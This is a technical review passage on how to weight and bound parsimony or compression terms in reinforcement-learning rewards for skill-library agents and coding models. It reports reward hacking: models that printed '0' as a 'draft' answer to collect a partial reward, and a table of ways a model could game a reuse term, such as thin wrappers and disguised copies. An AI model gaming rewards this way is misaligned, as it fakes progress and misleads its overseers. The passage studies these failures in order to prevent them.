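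Training uses groups of related tasks, so that skills from earlier tasks can help with later ones. Each group has 10 tasks for ALFWorld and WebShop, and 5 to 12 for mathematics. The library is empty at the start of each group. The trainer runs each group eight times and compares the total rewards.

SkillOS as a whole works well. On ALFWorld, the trained curator raised a small executor's success rate from 47.9% without a library to 61.2%. The executor reached 53.1% with the same curator before training, and only 50.7% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, as curator. It is harder to tell how much the compression term contributed.

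### What compression is worth

The reward for one run through a group is

task success + 1.0 × valid calls + 0.1 × content quality + 0.05 × compression.

Task success is the share of tasks solved, leaving out the first because the library is still empty. In a group of ten, it is an average over nine tasks, so one more success adds 1/9, or about 0.111. The last column of the table uses this to convert a full score on each part into successes:

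| Part | What it measures | Weight | Value of a full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Share of later tasks solved | 1 | 9 successes |
| Valid calls | Share of the curator's edits that run without error | 1.0 | 9 successes |
| Content quality | Another model's rating of the skills | 0.1 | 0.9 successes |
| Compression | How short the library is | 0.05 | 0.45 successes |

The compression score is

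average over the tasks of 1 − (library length / length of the curator's input),

with both lengths in tokens. It cannot exceed 1, a score that requires an empty library, so it adds at most 0.05 to the reward. In a group of n tasks, one success is worth 1/(n − 1), which is more than 0.05 in any group of 20 tasks or fewer. For the mathematics groups, a full compression score is worth between 0.2 and 0.55 successes.

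To make up for one lost success in a group of ten, the average ratio of library length to input length would have to fall by 0.111 / 0.05, or about 2.2, for example from 2.5 to 0.3.

Normal savings are much smaller. Suppose the input is always 3,000 tokens and the curator adds one 200-token skill after each of ten tasks. The ratio averages 0.367, so the compression score is 0.633. If the curator instead stops at three skills and later revises them without making them longer, the score is 0.82. The difference adds 0.0093 to the reward, about a twelfth of what one successful task adds.

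The low weight matters because SkillOS does not gate the compression term on the executor's success. A curator that kept the library empty would get the full 0.05 even when the executor failed.

### Why the same weight could dominate in longer groups

The compression score has no lower limit. A library three times as long as the input scores −2, which subtracts 0.10 from the reward. A library that long is unlikely during training because the groups are short and each starts with an empty library.

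Now suppose the curator in the example adds a 200-token skill after each of 100 tasks. The ratio averages 3.37, so the reward is 0.168 lower than with an empty library. Each success adds 1/99 to the reward, so the penalty cancels out about 17 successes. In the group of ten, adding skills at the same rate cancelled out about 0.17 of a success. Making the group ten times longer therefore makes the penalty about 100 times as large relative to the reward for one success.

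Libraries do reach this size in use. In *EASE*, a follow-up to SkillOS, Xiong and Tan (2026) ran SkillOS curators on a sequence of 134 ALFWorld tasks with each of three executors. The libraries averaged 57.7 skills, while the curators read and wrote about 3,300 tokens per task. Such a library would be longer than the curator's input if its skills averaged more than 58 tokens, and a file of instructions is usually longer than that. Training on sequences of this length with the same formula would require a much smaller weight or a lower bound on the score.

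### Length is a poor measure of duplication

Ouyang and colleagues designed the compression term to stop the curator from copying whole attempts into the library. A library that just repeated the input would score about zero on this term.

The compactness reward is less suitable for penalising recreation. Deleting one of two 200-token skills raises the reward by the same amount whether the two give the same advice or different advice. Only task success can distinguish the two cases, and only if a later task in the group needs the deleted advice.

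The score also depends on the length of the executor's attempt, so the term is not a fixed token budget, as Xiong and Tan note. A 1,000-token library scores 0.5 when the input is 2,000 tokens and 0.75 when it is 4,000. Failed attempts often continue until the step limit, so failing can raise the compression score. In this example, that would add only 0.00125 to the reward for a group of ten, far less than the 0.111 lost by failing. Xiong and Tan's curator also reads a summary of the executor's recent behaviour, which they exclude from the input length so that a longer summary cannot raise the score.

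The quality rating does not fill this gap, because the judge does not see the rest of the library. It checks whether a skill is general, reusable, specific enough to act on, and faithful to the attempt, so a well-written duplicate can get a high rating. Raising the rating for one of the ten edits from 0 to 1 adds 0.01 to the reward. In the earlier example, keeping a 200-token duplicate throughout the group lowers the reward by only 0.0033, so raising one edit's rating by a third of a point would cancel the penalty.

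The curator may also fail to detect an existing skill. It is instructed to insert a skill only if no relevant one exists, but it sees only the skills that the keyword search found. That search can easily miss a skill that gives the same advice in different words.

### The evidence from removing the term

Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of SkillOS without some of its parts and tested them on ALFWorld:

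| Version | Tasks solved | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full SkillOS | 61.2% | 18.9 |
| No compression reward | 60.0% | 19.3 |
| No quality reward | 58.6% | 20.1 |
| Unrelated tasks in each group | 57.3% | 20.6 |

Removing the compression reward lowered success by 1.2 percentage points, or fewer than two of the 140 test tasks. The full version's success rate had a standard deviation of 4.6 points over three runs. If the version without the reward varied as much, the standard error of the difference would be about 3.8 points, and a 95% confidence interval for the reward's benefit would run from roughly −9 to +12 points. The result is therefore compatible with the reward helping, hurting or having no effect. Even the largest drop in the table, from using unrelated tasks, is about one standard error.

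The comparison also omits the length of the libraries and the number of duplicates in them, which the term targets most directly. It reports only success and steps.

### From inserting skills to updating them

Early in training, almost all of the curator's edits inserted new skills. As training went on, the share of insertions fell and updates became more common. Deletions stayed rare but increased slightly, which Ouyang and colleagues take as a sign that rewarding conciseness works.

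The shift is encouraging, because a curator that improves an existing skill is less likely to recreate it. However, the ablation does not show what caused the shift, since it does not report the mix of edits for the version trained without the compression term. Several other parts of the training could have produced the same change:

- **Related tasks.** After the first few tasks in a group, the library often contains a relevant skill. Improving it may help with the remaining tasks, so the success reward alone could favour updates.
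- **Valid calls.** An update fails unless the curator gives the exact name of an existing skill, while an insertion has no such requirement. Updates may have become more common as the curator learned to make them correctly.
- **Following instructions.** The curator's instructions already favour updating when a relevant skill exists, and training may have made it better at following them.

The compression reward is also probably too small to be the main cause. In the earlier example, avoiding one 200-token insertion raises the reward by at most 0.0033.

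More updates do not necessarily mean a smaller library either. If a curator goes from ten insertions per group to ten insertions and ten updates, the share of insertions halves but the library gains as many skills as before. An update can also make a skill longer, as in the SkillZip experiments. Tracking the edits and the library's length, with and without the compression term, would help settle the question.

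### Smaller libraries with the same weight

*EASE* gives some evidence that other parts of the training affect library size more than the compression weight does. Xiong and Tan kept SkillOS's four reward terms, their weights and the groups of ten tasks. On ALFWorld, their libraries averaged 34.0 skills, compared with 57.7 for SkillOS, and success was 3.4 to 5.0 points higher. The search retrieved 66.7% of newly edited skills within the next 20 tasks, versus 48.6% for SkillOS.

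One major change was to train the curator only on edits that could have affected a later task. An insertion or update counts if the search later retrieves the skill, and a deletion counts if the search would have retrieved the deleted skill. The executor's later actions must also differ enough from those it takes without any skills. Removing both conditions lowered success by 4.8 to 6.5 points. Training on the same proportion of edits chosen at random was no better than training on all of them, so the benefit came from which edits were selected.

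Under this rule, deleting a skill that the search would never have retrieved does not count as a relevant edit. The curator therefore gets no direct training in removing unused skills, even though removing them raises the compression score. The libraries still ended up smaller, perhaps because the curator learned to write skills that later tasks would use. The study does not isolate the cause, since the curator also had the summary of the executor's behaviour.

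SkillOS and *EASE* also differ in how they turn the reward into a training signal. SkillOS subtracts the average reward of the eight runs from each run's reward, while *EASE* also divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose all eight runs have the same success, validity and quality scores, but four have a compression score of 0.8 and four a score of 0.6. Their rewards differ by 0.01. The advantages are +0.005 and −0.005 in SkillOS, but about +1 and −1 in *EASE*. The same weight on compression can therefore have a much stronger effect in *EASE* when the runs tie on everything else.

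### Pruning instead of penalising

A system can also let the library grow and remove weak skills later. The training method in *SkillFlow*, also from May 2026, uses a rule to do this and reviews the library when training stops improving. A separate model compares successful and failed attempts at the same task and writes new skills to address the difference.

SkillFlow scores each skill by its "flow", a measure of credit that is higher when the agent uses the skill at points that tend to lead to a high reward. It deletes a skill once its score has been below the library's average at a set number of reviews. A skill can score low because the agent rarely uses it or because it appears mainly in unsuccessful attempts.

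In one training run, SkillFlow created about 63 skills and ended with 11. The library grew to 22 skills before one round of pruning removed 14, then to 18 before another removed 8. Its composition was the same at training steps 195 and 250.

*SkillFlow* argues that creating many skills and pruning them works better than letting the library grow indefinitely. The researchers did not test this directly, because they did not train a version that kept every skill. They did find that performance fell when they removed the flow score from decisions about what to create or prune.

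Pruning is most likely to replace a penalty when skills are easy to create, extra ones do little harm before they are pruned, and the agent uses each skill often enough to judge it. It also helps if skills don't depend on each other. SkillFlow's skills are short, self-contained pieces of advice, so deleting one cannot break anything else, whereas deleting a shared function can break the code that calls it.

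The main weakness of pruning by use is that it can miss popular duplicates. Suppose two skills give identical advice and the agent uses each in 100 attempts, with equally good results. Both will look valuable, although the library needs only one. Removing the other requires comparing skills with each other, as SCAFFOLD's merging step does.

Rare skills have the opposite problem. If 1% of tasks need a particular skill, there is a 37% chance that none of the next 100 tasks will need it (0.99 to the power of 100). A rule that deletes skills after 100 tasks without use would often remove such a skill too early. *SkillFlow*'s comparison with the average creates another risk, because some skills will almost always score below average even if all are useful.

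Ding and colleagues suggest deciding what to compress based on how often agents retrieve a skill and how often it fails in use. These signals can identify skills worth reviewing, but they do not show whether a skill is redundant.

Pruning also doesn't teach the model to create fewer unnecessary skills. The model that writes SkillFlow's skills is not updated during training, so it learns nothing when the system deletes one. SkillOS trains its curator, the model that edits the library, so a penalty could in principle teach it to stop writing duplicates. This would work only if the penalty measured duplication and were large enough to affect what the curator learns.

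## Setting the weight and the bound of a parsimony term

A parsimony term has to be large enough to change what a model learns, but small enough that finishing the task still matters most. Trainers usually find this balance by trial and error, but they can work out part of it in advance, because limiting the size of the term also limits how much it can reduce task success.

### What a bound guarantees

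Let S(π) be the share of tasks that a policy π completes, and let S* be the highest share any policy could reach. Completing a task earns a reward of 1. Let π̂ be the policy that maximises the total reward, including the parsimony term.

Suppose every attempt, successful or not, loses a penalty between 0 and λ. The most successful policy then earns at least S* − λ. Since π̂ maximises the reward, it earns at least as much, and no policy can earn more than its success rate. Therefore

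S(π̂) ≥ S* − λ.

If the trainer gates the penalty, a failure earns 0 and a success earns between 1 − λ and 1. The most successful policy earns at least (1 − λ) × S*, and the same reasoning gives

S(π̂) ≥ (1 − λ) × S*.

With a bonus of up to β for successes, a success earns between 1 and 1 + β. The most successful policy earns at least S* even if it never gets the bonus, while π̂ earns at most (1 + β) × S(π̂). Therefore

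S(π̂) ≥ S* / (1 + β).

The table shows the lowest success rate each design allows on an easy and a hard set of tasks:

| Design | Best possible 90% | Best possible 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on every attempt, λ = 0.1 | 80% | 0% |
| Penalty on successes only, λ = 0.1 | 81% | 4.5% |
| Bonus for successes, β = 0.1 | 82% | 4.5% |
| Bonus for successes, β = 1 | 45% | 2.5% |

Gating makes little difference on the easy tasks, but on the hard ones it prevents the penalty from outweighing every success. A success-only bonus of β is equivalent to a gated penalty of β/(1 + β), because dividing all rewards by 1 + β doesn't change which policy is best. A bonus of 1 therefore distorts the choice of policy as much as a gated penalty of 0.5.

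These guarantees describe the policy with the highest possible reward, and training may stop well short of it. They also apply to the average over all training tasks, so a model could lose much more than λ on a few tasks. Finally, they cover success only as the tests measure it.

SAGE's bonus on the second task has β = 1, which guarantees only that the agent completes that task at least half as often as it could with the same library. An agent that always completes the second task without reusing a skill earns a reward of 1. One that always reuses a skill but completes the task only 51% of the time earns 1.02, so training would favour it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, however, the agent trained with the bonus solved slightly more tasks than the one trained on completion alone. Reuse was probably safe in AppWorld because the paired tasks were so similar.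 To guarantee 95% of the best success rate where reuse is riskier, β would have to be about 0.05.

### When doing nothing pays best

Without a bound, these guarantees no longer hold. Suppose a trainer subtracts 0.1 from the reward for every recreated function. An agent that completes 60% of its tasks and recreates seven functions per attempt earns 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1 on average, while an agent that submits an empty patch earns 0. If the first agent cannot learn to recreate fewer functions, it maximises its reward by submitting empty patches.

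Gating alone does not solve this, because a successful attempt that recreates 12 functions would earn 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, less than a failure earns. The penalty also needs a bound below 1, so that a success always earns more than a failure, however many functions it recreates.

A bounded penalty without gating can cause the same problem on hard tasks. If an agent has a 5% chance of success and always incurs the full penalty of 0.1, its average reward is −0.05 for trying and 0 for giving up. The compression term in SkillOS has a small weight but no lower limit, so none of the three guarantees applies to it.

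### A reward for one coding task

Here is a complete reward for a coding task, with gating and a bound:

reward = pass × (1 − λ × min(1, recreated functions / 4)), with λ = 0.1

"Pass" is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. The count of recreated functions leaves out the kinds of duplicate worth sparing.

| Recreated functions | Reward if the tests pass | Reward if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
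| 1 | 0.975 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.950 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.900 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.900 | 0 |

Recreating two functions reduces the reward for a pass by 0.05, so the agent will accept about five percentage points more risk of failure to avoid it. If it passes 90% of the time when it rewrites both functions, it earns a higher average reward by calling the existing ones as long as it passes more than 85.5% of the time (0.90 × 0.95).

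The weight can also be too small. In the earlier date-parser example, one call in fifty failed, while rewriting always worked. Calling the parser earns 0.98 on average and rewriting it earns 0.975 after the penalty, so reuse is only slightly better rewarded. If one call in thirty failed, training would still move the policy towards rewriting.

Ideally, the penalty for a copy would equal the harm it causes later. In the same example, nine extra parsers lowered the chance of completing the eleventh task by 0.35, or about 0.04 per copy, which is more than the 0.025 penalty used here. Real estimates would be much rougher, because the evidence on how much harm duplicates do is mixed. The covariant weights used in genetic programming can't replace these estimates, because they measure how strong a penalty must be to stop growth, not how much it may reduce success.

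Because of the cap, an agent that has already recreated four functions receives no extra penalty for a fifth. Replacing min(1, k/4) with k/(k + 2), where k is the number of recreated functions, keeps the same bound and the same penalty of 0.05 for two copies, but every further copy adds to the penalty. The fifth would add about 0.005.

Masud and colleagues recommend reporting how sensitive the results are to the weights and testing what each part of the reward adds to the final measure. For this reward, that would mean training with several values of λ, including zero, and comparing pass rates and duplication.

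### Why a tiny penalty can have a large effect

The guarantees assume that training maximises the average reward. Standard GRPO doesn't quite do this, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) proves that, with pass-or-fail rewards alone, the length of the update equals the group's standard deviation, which is largest when half the attempts pass and zero when all pass or all fail. With a parsimony term, the update can be nonzero even when every attempt passes. If four attempts pass and one loses 0.025 for recreating an existing function, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.975. Dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +0.58, +0.58, +0.58 and −1.73. These are the same advantages as when three attempts pass and one fails, so training discourages the copy as strongly as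 it would a failure.

Making λ smaller doesn't help. Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, derive the general result. If every attempt in a group succeeds and attempt i has an unweighted parsimony score of bᵢ, then

Aᵢ = λ(bᵢ − b̄) / (λs + ε) = (bᵢ − b̄) / (s + ε/λ).

Here b̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, and ε is a constant that prevents division by zero. Because ε is tiny, the weight almost cancels out. Gwak and Ritter used a gated term that could change the reward by at most 0.05, and it still produced full-size advantages in unanimous groups.

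The weight still matters in groups that mix passes and failures. If two attempts pass cleanly, one passes with a copy and one fails, the advantages are about +0.60, +0.60, +0.54 and −1.73. The copy lowers the advantage only slightly here, but mixed groups become rarer as the model improves. With eight attempts per group, all eight pass in 0.4% of groups when the pass rate is 50%, and in 66% when it is 95%. The parsimony term may therefore determine most of the updates late in training.

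This is partly good, because the term is meant to favour the tidiest of several passing attempts. But a few successes can hide a real risk of failure.

For example, suppose rewriting a helper function always works, while calling the existing one sometimes fails. Each group contains two attempts of each kind, and rewriting carries a negligible penalty. When all four pass, each call gets +1 and each rewrite gets −1. When one call fails, that call gets −1.73 and the others get +0.58. Averaged over many groups, training favours calling the function until about 37% of the calls fail. If the trainer only subtracts the mean, training favours calling only while the failure rate is below the penalty, as assumed in the guarantees.

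The same effect can magnify errors in the parsimony score. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division by the standard deviation improved results when the reward was finely graded and noisy, but made little difference when it was sparse and exact. A similarity score from an embedding model is finely graded and noisy. If an error makes one of four equally tidy attempts score slightly worse, the division turns that error into a full-size penalty.

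*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a study of length penalties, describes a related problem in groups where 15 of 16 answers are correct. Since the advantages in a group sum to zero, a correct answer of above-average length may get a negative advantage, so training discourages it. The study therefore sets its penalty so that, where possible, a correct answer of average length does not get a negative advantage.

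### Ways to keep the weight meaningful

SAGE and SkillOS avoid the problem because they only subtract the group's mean. Other remedies keep some form of scaling. The table compares them for a group with three clean passes and one other attempt, using the coding reward above:

| Method | The other attempt passes with one copy | The other attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by the group's standard deviation | −1.73 | −1.73 |
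| Subtract the mean only | −0.02 | −0.75 |
| Divide by a standard deviation for the whole batch, here 0.4 | −0.05 | −1.88 |
| Normalise each reward separately, then give parsimony a weight of 0.1 | −0.17 | −1.73 |

Subtracting only the mean may leave the second reward too weak to learn from. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to call software tools, using one reward for correct calls and another for the required output format. With standard GRPO, 76.3% of the model's outputs had the correct format. Without the division by the standard deviation, none did, although the model's accuracy was nearly as high. The cause is unclear.

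*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) scaled advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch. The reward for its recommendation models was based on the share of people who had named an item, and dividing by each group's standard deviation could give an item named by one person the same advantage as an item named by 40. One run with group-level division diverged after about 850 steps, while the same model kept improving with batch-level scaling. A different model did better with the usual group-level division.

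Liu and colleagues' GDPO normalises the task reward and the second reward separately, multiplies each by its weight and adds them, then rescales the totals across the whole batch. In the example with two calls and two rewrites, a parsimony weight of 0.1 would lower the tolerated failure rate from 37% to about 9%. The drawback is that normalising removes information about the size of the differences between attempts. If one attempt has copies and the other three have none, that attempt gets the same parsimony advantage whether it has one copy or four.

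A trainer can also check whether the parsimony score itself is helping. Gwak and Ritter suggest a control run that shuffles these scores among the successful attempts in each group, so the advantages keep the same sizes but no longer depend on what each attempt did. If duplication falls just as much in the control run, the score isn't responsible.

### A length limit for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before they answer, and several groups have tried to shorten them through the reward. These experiments are the closest large-scale test of how a parsimony term affects success. Liu and colleagues gave a model that solves mathematics problems 1 point for a correct answer and another point for length:

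length reward = 1 if the response has at most 4,000 tokens, and 0 otherwise.

In a second version, the model got the length reward only if its answer was also correct. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

| Training | Correct | Over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Length reward for every answer, GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
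| Length reward for every answer, GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Length reward for correct answers, GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Length reward for correct answers, GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Without gating, a short wrong answer earned as much as a long correct one. An ungated term with a weight of 1 therefore guarantees nothing, and the reward allowed a much larger fall in accuracy than the 5.2 points seen under GRPO. With gating and separate normalisation, accuracy rose by 2.3 points and most of the reduction in length remained.

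The contest has few problems, so a difference of a few points may be due to one or two of them. The comparison also doesn't include a model trained on correctness alone, so it doesn't show how much the length reward reduced accuracy. On MATH, an easier set, accuracy stayed between 93.2% and 94.1% in every version, perhaps because its problems rarely need a long answer.

In the experiments without gating, lowering the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.5 hardly changed how often the model exceeded the limit, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Liu and colleagues explain that a model tends to maximise whichever reward is easier, almost regardless of the weights. In another of their runs, the model learned to keep its answers short within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell. With gating, lowering the weight relaxed the limit steadily.

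Writing fewer functions is also easier than solving a hard task, so a parsimony term could behave the same way. It is therefore better to add gating before tuning the weight.

### Models that settled for a partial reward

Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) present *Agnostics*, a method for training models to write code in less common programming languages. They tested a partial reward of 0.2 for programs that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer, while correct programs still earned 1. They hoped that writing code that runs would be a step towards writing correct code.

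Instead, the models learned to collect the partial reward of 0.2. They often said they were giving a "draft" answer and wrote a program that ignored the problem, for example by printing "0". During training, the partial reward rose faster than the full one. Two models trained this way solved 13.3% and 15.6% of the held-out problems, compared with 24.8% for a model trained without the partial reward.

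If a serious attempt at a hard problem is correct 5% of the time, runs but gives a wrong answer 45% of the time, and crashes otherwise, it earns 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.14 on average. Printing "0" earns more, because it gets 0.2 every time.

The loss of 9 to 11 points is within the bound, since a partial reward of 0.2 can lower the success rate by up to 20 points, as can an ungated penalty with λ = 0.2. The training method also divided advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so in a group with no correct program, the programs that merely ran would have received full-size advantages even if the partial reward had been 0.01.

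Gating a parsimony term prevents this kind of gaming, since a failed attempt earns nothing for being tidy. But the model then learns nothing from the term on tasks it always fails. In *Beyond Execution*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) found both sides of this trade-off when they trained code models without running tests. A reward for valid syntax alone led to a score of 7.3 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, compared with 14.9 for a reward based on tests and 15.5 for one based on Pylint, a tool that reports likely errors and poor style. A broad measure of quality can therefore help a model that rarely passes the tests. A measure of duplication is much narrower, so there is less reason to expect it to lead a struggling model to correct code.

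### How a model could game the term

Gating stops a model from earning a parsimony reward for failed work, but a model can also pass the tests and only appear to reuse code. Every safeguard against this has a cost:

| Way of gaming the term | Countermeasure | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thin wrappers, which call an existing function and add almost nothing | Merge short functions into their callers before measuring | Removes credit for useful wrappers, such as one that isolates an outside service |
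| Pointless calls, whose results the program does not need | Remove the call and run the tests again | At least one extra test run for every call checked |
| One function with many switches | Measure branching and the length of calls as well as the number of functions | May reward splitting functions that belong together |
| Disguised copies, which do the same job in different code | Run both functions on the same inputs and compare the results | Hard for functions that change files or databases |
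| Compressed, unreadable code | Give no extra reward for code shorter than a readable reference solution | Someone has to write the reference |
| Refusing to create a function that the program needs | Penalise only recreated functions and look for copied blocks inside longer ones | Needs a more complicated detector, which makes more mistakes |

The function with many switches might look like this:

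```python
def handle(data, mode):
    if mode == "date":
        return parse_date(data)
    if mode == "price":
        return convert_price(data)
    if mode == "invoice":
        return send_invoice(data)
```

A function that combines three unrelated jobs replaces three entry points with one, so a reward for having few functions could favour it. But a developer who changes one job then has to edit code that the other two depend on. A genuine generalisation, such as a date parser that accepts any separator, shares most of its logic between its uses. Counting branches alone would not always distinguish the two kinds of function, because a good general function may need several options.

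Comparing behaviour is the best way to catch disguised copies, but it can flag functions that ought to stay separate, such as the date parsers for two suppliers in the earlier example. The result also depends on the test inputs, since two functions can agree on a hundred ordinary dates and differ on 29 February.

An agent has the strongest incentive to avoid creating functions when the penalty applies to every new one. It could paste the same ten lines into three existing functions and add no new ones. The coding reward above would not penalise this duplication either, because it counts only recreated functions. To detect it, the detector has to compare blocks of code, which produces more accidental matches.

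Since the countermeasures create incentives of their own, it helps to keep at least one measure out of the reward. For example, a trainer could give the agent the follow-up tasks suggested earlier, which change a shared rule, and count how many places it has to edit. If the parsimony score keeps improving but this number does not fall, the agent is probably gaming the term. Masud and colleagues similarly recommend checking during training whether the reward and the real goal have begun to diverge.

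### Penalising attempts that resemble each other

Redundancy-aware training, introduced in May 2026, also adds a term for similarity to a reward for passing tests, but its purpose is different. Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, wanted models to try different solutions when they get several attempts at a problem. Their reward for a group of attempts is

number of correct programs + λ × (1 − average similarity between pairs of programs).

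They measure similarity with JPlag, a program that universities use to detect plagiarism. It largely ignores variable names and code layout. In one example, two programs with the same structure but different names had a JPlag similarity of 1.00, while a comparison of their words gave only 0.45. Each attempt gets credit for how much it raises the group's diversity.

The method worked well on short programming problems. On MBPP, a set of basic Python tasks, a model with 8 billion parameters solved 90.0% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 79.1% after training on correctness alone. With ten attempts, it solved 98.5% instead of 88.0%. The gains were smaller on harder problems, where one of the three models did slightly worse on the first attempt. When Le Bronnec and colleagues removed the reward for correctness, the programs became more diverse but rarely worked, which is another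 reason not to reward a secondary quality by itself.

This reward would discourage reuse. Suppose three of four attempts call `parse_date` in the same way and the fourth writes a new parser. If, for simplicity, the three calls have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to the new parser, the group's diversity is 0.5. Without the new parser it would be 0, so that attempt gets a diversity advantage of +0.5. Without one of the calls it would be 0.67, so each call gets −0.17. If all four attempts pass, training favours the one that recreated the function.

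Dividing by the standard deviation also distorts rewards of this kind. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculated where training with a diversity bonus would settle and found that the division moved this point by up to 0.19. Models trained with groups of four and eight attempts settled within 0.01 of the predicted point.

To penalise recreation instead, a trainer could use JPlag to compare each attempt's new functions with those already in the repository, rather than with other attempts. This would catch renamed or reformatted copies. It would miss many functions that do the same job in different code, and training against the detector would encourage the model to write more of them.
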